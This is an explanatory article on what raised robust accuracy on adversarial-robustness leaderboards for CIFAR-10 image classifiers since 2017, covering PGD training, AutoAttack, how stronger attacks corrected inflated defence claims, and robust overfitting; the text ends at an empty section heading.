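# What raised robust accuracy on adversarial robustness leaderboards since 2017

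## What the leaderboards measure and how the scores rose

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network misclassify a picture. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it still classifies these pictures correctly.

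Much of the work on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Networks train on 50,000 of them and are tested on the other 10,000. Recognising the unaltered images is close to a solved problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of the test images correctly.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for comparing defences, includes an ordinarily trained network for reference. It classifies 94.78% of unmodified images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed a training method that scores 44.04% on the attacked images, and the best entry, from 2024, scores 73.71%. Between those two results, researchers changed the loss functions, the training images, the size of the networks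 and the attacks used for evaluation. They often changed several of these at once, so the total gain doesn't reveal which changes mattered.

### What the attacker may do

A network receives a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers. The image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard lets the attacker change all of these values, each by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. They call it the ℓ∞ radius, or ε, since the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest single entry. The main leaderboard for ImageNet, a far larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, uses 4/255.

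A threat model consists of the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). They took their radii from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that an image's true class should stay the same. They also concede that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A real attacker could shift an image or alter its colours, which the ℓ∞ cap does not cover.

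Two numbers describe a classifier under this threat model. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the radius. This is a hard standard because a single change that causes a misclassification makes the image count as an error, and even an attacker limited to whole numbers can choose among up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values. The unmodified image is also within the radius, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

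### One step of plain PGD training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make a loss small on average over the training images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Mądry and colleagues kept this loss but put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

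Here x is an image, y its correct class, δ the attacker's change, f the network and θ its weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The objective is attractive because a very small value would guarantee a small loss for every allowed change, not just those that a particular attack produces.

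Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. The attacker keeps only its sign and moves every value by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. Dropping the magnitudes looks wasteful but follows from the threat model. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, and each pixel had its own separate allowance, the best move would be to spend the full allowance on every pixel, however weak its individual effect. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which clips each value back to within ε of the original. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion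 Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the same update for current training recipes, with a projection that also keeps every value inside the valid pixel range. (The name says "descent" although the loss climbs, because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. For each batch of labeled training images, the program first adds a random change within the radius to each image, so that the attack does not always start from the same point. A pixel value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random change moves it to 117. The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. If a higher value raises the loss, 117 becomes 119. The program computes the next gradient from the altered image,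 and if the sign stays the same at each step, the value rises to 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would give 129, which is outside the radius, so the program projects it back to 128, where it stays unless the sign flips. Each step updates all 3,072 values in the image at once.

After the seventh step, the program feeds the attacked images to the network with their correct labels, computes the cross-entropy, and only then takes the gradient with respect to the weights and updates them. It then discards the attacked images. The next time the same photograph comes up, the attack starts from a new random point, against the updated network.

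"Plain PGD training" refers to this loop. It takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training iteration with ten attack steps, now the common choice, takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

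The loop could fail if PGD got stuck on weak changes and missed much worse ones. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five examples each from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each example. The runs ended at changes that lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would find anything much worse than PGD does. The results are decent evidence about typical behaviour, but the researchers noted that they do not rule out isolated changes with a far higher loss.

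Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that updating the weights on attacked images lowers the min-max objective, provided that the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds, because PGD only approximates the maximum and the standard components of these networks make the loss not smooth. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training.

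Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the training attack. A network trained on changes from a single large gradient step, the method then used to save computation, learned to cope with only that kind of change and showed no robustness to PGD at the radius of 8. When trained with PGD, the wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same network reached 95.2% clean accuracy under ordinary training. The paper called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

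### Why a score under attack is an upper bound

The 45.8% was the lowest of several scores for the same network under different attacks. It scored 56.1% under the one-step attack and 50.0% under seven-step PGD. It scored 64.2% under seven-step PGD when the attacker had no access to the network and had to compute the changes on an independently trained copy.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might fool the network on more images. How close it comes to that value depends on the attack's strength. Computing the true value is impractical because, as Croce and colleagues point out, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's entry for Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, somewhat below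 their own measurement.

Certified methods prove, image by image, that no change within the radius can alter the network's answer. Counting only the images with such a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. The lower bound is often far too low, especially when the network was not trained for certification. The leaderboard gives both bounds for a small five-layer network from 2020 that was trained for provable robustness. It scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% provably, so its true robust accuracy lies between two figures that are 0.4 points, or 40 test images, apart, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Huang, Chen and Lin note that among much larger networks, certified defences often slow the classifier down considerably or are less robust to actual attacks than adversarially trained networks. The leaderboard gives no provable figure for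 the 73.71% record, which shows only that AutoAttack failed on that share of the images.

### What RobustBench accepts and prints

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in 2020 because the literature had become hard to read, with more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and many defences that owed their high scores to weak attacks. The team ran the same strong attack on every defence itself and accepted only defences on which it expected that attack to work.

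A network must therefore have usable gradients. Some defences round the input to a few coarse levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, although changes that would fool the network still exist. The network must also be deterministic. If its output for the same image varies from run to run, the attacker's gradients become noisy, and robust accuracy no longer has quite the same definition. Nor may the network run an optimisation for each image at test time, as some defences do, because an attacker would have to differentiate through that optimisation, which is difficult or takes a very large amount of computation. In the experience of Croce and colleagues, uncertified defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Entrants must also describe their method in a public paper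 and share the trained network, though not necessarily with the public.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard. The rules would exclude a randomised defence even if it worked. Nearly all the entries near the top use some form of adversarial training. The method that set the 2024 record still uses the loop described above, with ten attack steps instead of seven, though much else has changed.

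The leaderboard lists two robust accuracies for each entry. One comes from AutoAttack. The other, "best known", is the lowest value from any evaluation, including attacks designed for that one defence, and it determines the ranking. The two figures agree to within a few hundredths of a point for most entries, but when they differ, the choice between them can decide who holds the record. In 2021 one group attached a block based on differential equations to an existing network with a best-known score of 66.56%. AutoAttack put the new network at 71.28%, which would have been a record by more than four points. Evaluators then attacked it with changes computed against the original network, and the score fell to 64.20%, lower than before the block was added. In 2024, adding an operator called MeanSparse to the 73.71% network raised the AutoAttack figure to 75.28%, but an attack that replaced the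 operator's gradient with an approximation brought the figure down to 73.10%. Sorting by AutoAttack accuracy therefore gives a different winner, and Bunzel, who sorts this way, names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

Another column, "extra data", has a tick if the network trained on real images from outside the benchmark's own training set. Images sampled from a generative model do not count. The 73.71% network trained on 300 million generated images, but it has a cross in this column, as does a network trained only on the original 50,000 photographs. The convention has a rationale, because the generator has usually learned from those same 50,000 photographs and so adds no new real ones. However, filtering the leaderboard for entries without extra data does not exclude networks trained on generated images. The maintainers record the number of generated images in small notes under the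 titles.

### The records on CIFAR-10

The table below gives two series of AutoAttack scores at radius 8/255. The left-hand series, from the RobustBench leaderboard as of 2 April 2026, allows any training images. After Mądry and colleagues, it lists Carmon and colleagues (2019), Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), who all added real images, and then Wang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues (both 2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues, who added generated ones. The right-hand series allows no added images, real or generated. Huang, Lu and colleagues compiled it in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, up to their own result, which the table dates to 2022. It includes TRADES, a loss function by Zhang and colleagues (2019), and the early stopping of Rice and colleagues (2020). Both series leave out some short-lived records.

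| Year | Best score, any training images (%) | Images added | Clean accuracy (%) | Best score, no added images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04 (Mądry) | none | 87.14 | 44.04 (Mądry) |
| 2019 | 59.53 (Carmon) | real | 89.69 | 53.08 (Zhang) |
| 2020 | 65.88 (Gowal) | real | 91.10 | 53.42 (Rice), then 57.20 (Gowal) |
| 2021 | 66.58 (Rebuffi) | real | 92.23 | 60.07 (Rebuffi) |
| 2022 | no new record | – | – | 61.10 (Huang, Lu) |
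| 2023 | 70.69 (Wang), then 71.07 (Peng) | 50 million generated | 93.25, then 93.27 | – |
| 2024 | 73.71 (Bartoldson) | 300 million generated | 93.68 | – |

The table gives the year each method appeared, but the scores come from AutoAttack, which dates from 2020. Scores for the 2017 and 2019 methods are therefore later re-evaluations with a stronger attack. This makes the rows comparable, but the table doesn't show how robust people thought the older methods were at the time.

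From first row to last, the left-hand series rises by 29.67 points. The right-hand series rises by 17.06 points and stops two years earlier. Over the same period the networks grew, and training settings and loss functions changed, so neither rise can be attributed to a single cause, and the difference between them does not measure the contribution of added images. The 2017 entry uses WRN-34-10 (a WideResNet, the standard family of networks in this field, with 34 layers and a width multiplier of 10), the 2021 record uses WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, and the 2024 record uses the still deeper WRN-94-16.

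The record holders' accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy) also rose, from 87.14% to 93.68%. The 2024 record holder is still almost six points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary classifier, and according to Bunzel, the ten entries with the highest AutoAttack scores trail that classifier by 5.85 points on average.

The right-hand series needs slightly more caution than the left. Its last two figures, 60.07 and 61.10, come from papers and do not appear in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. The highest entry there that is not marked as using extra data or synthetic images is a WRN-34-20 from 2024, at 58.09%. According to the leaderboard, the TRADES entry uses a radius of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, so its 53.08% was measured against a very slightly weaker attacker than the other entries faced.

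No newer entry had reached the leaderboard by the middle of 2026. The documentation that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software still listed the 73.71% network first in May, and Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 entries at this radius in a paper of July 2026, the latest from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a large vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with the help of 50 million generated images. It reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Its AutoAttack score is 1.26 points above the 2024 record, though Wu and colleagues compared it with the 71.07% of 2023.

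## How stronger attacks corrected earlier claims

All the scores in the table of records come from AutoAttack, but the original papers mostly reported higher ones. Each team chose the attack and settings used to test its own defence. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a higher score can come from either a better network or a weaker attack.

### How a weak attack produces a high score

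Some robustness claims were too high because the attack stopped too early. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a defence that trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. The defence's paper had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, about a third of the usual radius, using ten-step attacks. On the same network, tripling the step size cut the figure to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 then cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it further to 7%, and a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, lowered it to 0%.

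Gradient masking is harder to spot. A defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for an attacker to follow, even though small changes to the input would still fool it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. First, a component such as rounding may have no derivative, or arithmetic errors may make the gradient wrong. Second, random choices at test time may make the gradient differ from run to run. Third, the defence may feed its output back into itself so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

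They also built an attack for each kind of defense. If a component has no derivative, the attacker runs the network normally forwards but computes gradients with a similar smooth function in that component's place (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). If the defense uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). If the defense runs a long loop, the attacker searches directly among the inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

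Athalye and colleagues tested these attacks on nine defences without proofs of robustness that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, and reduced the robust accuracy of the four tested on CIFAR-10 to between 0% and 9%. Plain PGD training kept 47% at a radius of 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict the claims in its paper.

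Masking can also arise without any unusual component, from the size of the network's raw class scores, which researchers call logits. Write z for the logits, p for the probabilities that the network computes from them, and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If a network is almost certain of the correct class, that class's probability p_y is nearly 1 and every other probability p_i is nearly 0, so every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nearly zero and the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. Multiplying all logits by a large constant therefore protects a network from PGD without changing any of its decisions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble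 of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network where almost all gradient entries were zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with access.
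- An attacker with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger radius does not help the attacker.

The researchers who proposed the checklist for gradient obfuscation warned that it might not catch every case, but others began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) use randomised defences to argue that passing the checklist is not enough to rule out obfuscation. Researchers can also misread the signs of obfuscation. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied, built on error-correcting codes, still scored nearly 40% at a radius of 0.5, and its paper took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against obfuscation. But at that radius an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so a score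 far above chance on ten classes showed that the attack had failed.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted an evaluation that needs no tuning by the user. Two of AutoAttack's parts are versions of their own Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. The first step size is twice the perturbation radius, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. With the standard budget of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Each update combines three quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one, to keep large early steps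 from destabilizing the search.

The first attack runs Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be immune to the scale of the logits, the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here r is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The numerator is r minus the correct class's logit, so the loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. Because of the denominator, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the loss. If the first class is correct, logits of 10, 4 and 1 give a loss of −6/9, or about −0.67. Logits of 1,000, 400 and 100 give the same loss, but their cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic.

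The loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks, the best version of PGD that Croce and Hein tried with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss left 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to their new loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this loss, which replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with one chosen wrong class and adjusts the denominator. It targets nine classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. A network trained with feature scattering had 48.96% robust accuracy under the untargeted form but 37.29% under the targeted one.

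The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between two classes, rather than raising the loss within a fixed radius. It treats that boundary as locally straight and succeeds if the change fits within the radius. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, and an image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds.

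The table gives Croce and Hein's results for six CIFAR-10 networks. All figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly, and "claimed" is the figure they list as originally reported.

| Defence | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training (Mądry) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
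| Added real images (Carmon) | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, no adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

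No single attack gives a reliable estimate of robust accuracy for all six networks. For the first two, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within about two points, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is several points weaker. The next two networks were also trained on attacked images, but the cross-entropy attack misses about two thirds of the images that the four attacks together can break. Networks trained with MART, a loss function from 2020, show a milder form of this masking. The Max-Mahalanobis network is the extreme case, with 89.48% robust accuracy under one loss and 0% under another. On the last network, FAB finds no adversarial examples and Square Attack is the strongest.

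### Re-testing about 50 published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, most of them from recent conference papers. It found lower robust accuracy than originally published for all but one network. For that network, its figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an evaluation using 180 restarts of PGD. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for thirteen networks, including eight where it fell by more than 30. Six networks ended at about 1% or below, including a defence for handwritten digits that fell from 64.25% to zero.

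The losses were very uneven. Of the 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten that came out most robust lost at most 4.58 points each, and all ten used forms of adversarial training. The large losses were mostly among the less robust networks. Seven networks had published figures above the 47.04% listed for plain PGD training, and AutoAttack put all seven below it. Adversarial interpolation had the highest published figure in early 2020, at 68.7%. The best network in the re-test was Carmon's, at 59.53%, and no verified CIFAR-10 entry passed 68.7% until 2023.

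Randomised defences did worse. Croce and Hein attacked them using gradients averaged over 20 random draws, and all nine evaluations came out 5.9 to 37.7 points below the published figures, seven of them by more than ten points. The robust accuracy of a classifier built as an energy-based model, a type of generative model, fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

Diffusion purification, a later defence, adds random noise to the incoming image and then uses a generative model to remove it over many steps, to try to remove the attacker's changes too. In early evaluations, some of these defences scored higher than the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Attacks that averaged over the noise and followed the gradient through the whole process then removed a large part of the claimed robustness.

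### Thirteen defences against hand-made attacks

By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined how well researchers were doing this. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing them for variety and before knowing which would fail. They got past all thirteen, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques, and their successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the papers. Researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results.

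Not all of the thirteen defenses have directly comparable figures, since some detect attacks instead of resisting them and one is for speech recognition. The table lists five that do, all on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255.

| Defence | Design | Original attack (%) | Better attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0 | 0.16 |
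| Error-correcting codes | combines many yes/no classifiers into a codeword | 57 | under 5 |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with other images and averages the answers | about 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50 | 32 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | trains one detector per class and picks the highest score | 55 | 37 |

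The k-winners-take-all design deliberately masks gradients. A tiny change to the input alters which activations are largest, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient on one plateau doesn't help predict the loss on the next. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image and followed the average, which points downhill over a wider region. Robust accuracy under this attack was 0.16%, far worse than adversarial training without k-winners-take-all.

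The same thing happened on a smaller scale with ME-Net. Its original evaluation accounted for the reconstruction step but not properly for the random deletion. Averaging the attack over 40 random masks reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during ME-Net's training was too weak to produce the worst cases, so the network never learned to handle them. With Mixup inference, 43.9% remained, about the same as the underlying adversarially trained network scored without the defence (42.5%). The robustness left in the table appears to come mostly from adversarial training.

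Detectors failed for a related reason. One detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores (logits) shift suspiciously, and its paper claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks produce unusual logits because PGD drives the network to extreme confidence in the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues changed the image until its logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Once they also made those logits stable under noise, the detector caught none of the attacks.

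"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that no automatic tool, including AutoAttack, can evaluate every defence, because someone can build a fragile network that stops any fixed attack. AutoAttack had covered four of the paper's thirteen defences and had only partly succeeded on two that hand-made attacks broke completely. It cannot be applied to detectors at all.

### Corrections on the leaderboard

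RobustBench has had to make this kind of correction several times. For example, its k-winners-take-all entry, a different network from the one Tramèr and colleagues attacked, had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. They then added an automatic warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since an attack without gradients shouldn't find much that the others missed.

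The entry with the differential-equation block, which fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, carries this warning. MeanSparse does not, although its robust accuracy was also overestimated. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an operator before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. If an internal value lies within a set number of standard deviations of its channel's average over the training images, the operator replaces it with that average. Other values are left unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

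The MeanSparse operator's output is constant inside the flattened band, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues add the operator only after training because the zero gradient would hinder training, but it also hinders Auto-PGD. They reported that MeanSparse raised the 71.07% network of Peng and colleagues to 72.08% under AutoAttack. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with BPDA, the score was 68.94%, 2.13 points lower than without the operator. The same attack reduced the version built on the 2024 record holder to 73.10%, also below its starting point. The apparent gains of 1.01 and 1.57 points were therefore artifacts of the original AutoAttack evaluation.

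### What the corrections did to the record

All of these corrections lowered the reported robust accuracy. A stronger attack can only reduce the number of images counted as robust, so better evaluation cannot have contributed to the rise from 44.04% to 73.71%. It directly removed false records, some of which would otherwise have stood for years.

AutoAttack also slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the earliest model, from Mądry and colleagues. The leaderboard lists it at 44.04%, 1.76 points below the 45.8% they measured with 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein list the reported value as 47.04%, which makes the correction 3.00 points. The two sources evidently describe slightly different measurements. The clean accuracies also differ slightly (87.3% in the paper, 87.14% on the leaderboard), so the gap may not be entirely due to the attack.

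Lowering the first entry did not exaggerate the first big gain after it, because the 2019 record of Carmon and colleagues fell by nearly the same amount, from 62.5% to 59.53%. That record's gain over plain PGD training was 15.46 points in the published figures and is 15.49 points under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein complained that researchers could not tell good ideas from bad ones. A common test presumably helped indirectly by letting later teams build on methods that worked. Nobody can measure this benefit, and it would show up as better training methods.

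### Whether networks have become overfitted to AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, so researchers can run it while developing a defence and keep whatever scores well. Recent networks might therefore resist these four attacks better than they resist attacks in general. If so, part of the measured rise in robust accuracy since 2020 would again be false.

The leaderboard offers some evidence against this for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Eleven CIFAR-10 entries, from three papers led by Gowal or Rebuffi, were also tested with MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD towards each wrong class separately. The extra attack lowered one network from 57.20% to 57.14% and another from 66.11% to 66.10%. The largest drop was 0.13 points, or 13 test images, on a small network that fell from 58.63% to 58.50%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the attack lowered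 a 42.67% entry by 0.01 points.

MultiTargeted is closely related to targeted Auto-PGD, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The original network of Mądry and colleagues provides better support, because outsiders have attacked it repeatedly on its own public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues noted that the best attack there beat the second best by only 0.03 points, and the second beat the third by 0.04. Many people have tried for years and the best results are this close, so known methods probably can't do much better. Croce and colleagues also cautioned that some attacks may by now be tuned to that network.

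The differential-equation block, MeanSparse and k-winners-take-all, whose failures are described above, all add or swap in a component that interferes with gradients. The 2023 and 2024 record holders are conventional networks trained on attacked images and have no such component. Their "best known" scores equal their AutoAttack scores only because nobody has submitted a lower one, and they have had far less outside scrutiny than the 2017 network. Still, an error as large as the worst of the eleven would reduce the 29.67-point rise by 0.13 points.

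## Early stopping, weight decay and other training settings

Stronger attacks only lowered the scores, so the rise must come from networks that resist attacks better. A large part of it needed no new loss function, added images or bigger network. The leaderboard's entry for plain PGD training scores 44.04%. By 2020 the same loss on the same type of network reached 52.19%, because researchers had started paying attention to settings they used to overlook, such as when to stop training.

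### Robust overfitting

Training goes over the same images many times, and each full pass is an epoch. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and many recipes cut it by a factor of ten at one or two fixed points during training. Ordinary training often continues for as long as possible, because accuracy on test images usually keeps improving even after the network fits every training image.

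Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robustness on test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network misclassified 43.2% of the test images under a ten-step PGD attack, the lowest error of the run. That error rose to 51.4% by the end, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

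The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table converts their errors to robust accuracy under PGD. "Final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Radius | Best during training (%) | Final (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
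| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain of the four. Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released network whose original schedule they could not establish. Its accuracy also had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last epochs. Still, the drop is large, and here clean accuracy fell too.

Robust overfitting persists in a larger network. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, which leaves a gap of seven points. The network resists attacks on the training images, but this resistance fails to carry over to new ones, so the cause is not a weak training attack, as it was in the failure of one-step training.

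### Stopping early without using the test set

An old remedy is to save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) at regular intervals and keep the best one instead of the last. On CIFAR-10 this recovers all 8.2 points of lost robust accuracy.

It also changed how researchers read earlier results. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for their TRADES loss function, and people took this as a clear advance on plain PGD training. Their published code stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues found that the error rose to 50.6% when TRADES training ran to the end. They also stopped plain PGD training early, using the TRADES paper's architecture and attack, and got 42.3%, which showed that a good part of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from the stopping point.

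Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. They penalised large weights, blanked out random patches of the images (Cutout) and blended pairs of images (MixUp). Networks trained to the end reached 51.2% robust accuracy with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, against 53.1% for early stopping alone. Weak versions of these remedies did not prevent the overfitting, and strong ones restricted the network too much. Adding them to early stopping gained at most 0.4 points, and only extra images gave a clear improvement.

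Researchers can easily misuse early stopping by picking the checkpoint that scores best on the test images. The test score then no longer measures performance on unseen data. Each checkpoint's score is partly luck, so the best of 200 scores is probably too high. The 43.2% above comes from a checkpoint chosen this way.

Researchers can avoid choosing a checkpoint on the test set by setting aside some training images and using those instead. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The checkpoint they selected this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set therefore lowered the reported error by only 0.2 points, or 20 test images. The bias may be larger in other settings. In their runs with extra images, robust test error kept fluctuating over a range of almost ten points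 even after training had levelled off, so the best checkpoint in such a run depends more on luck.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained two networks for each setting and used 1,024 held-out images to choose both the checkpoint and the better network. Their 57.20% robust accuracy, the 2020 record without extra training images, is therefore not biased by selection on the test images.

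### Which settings matter

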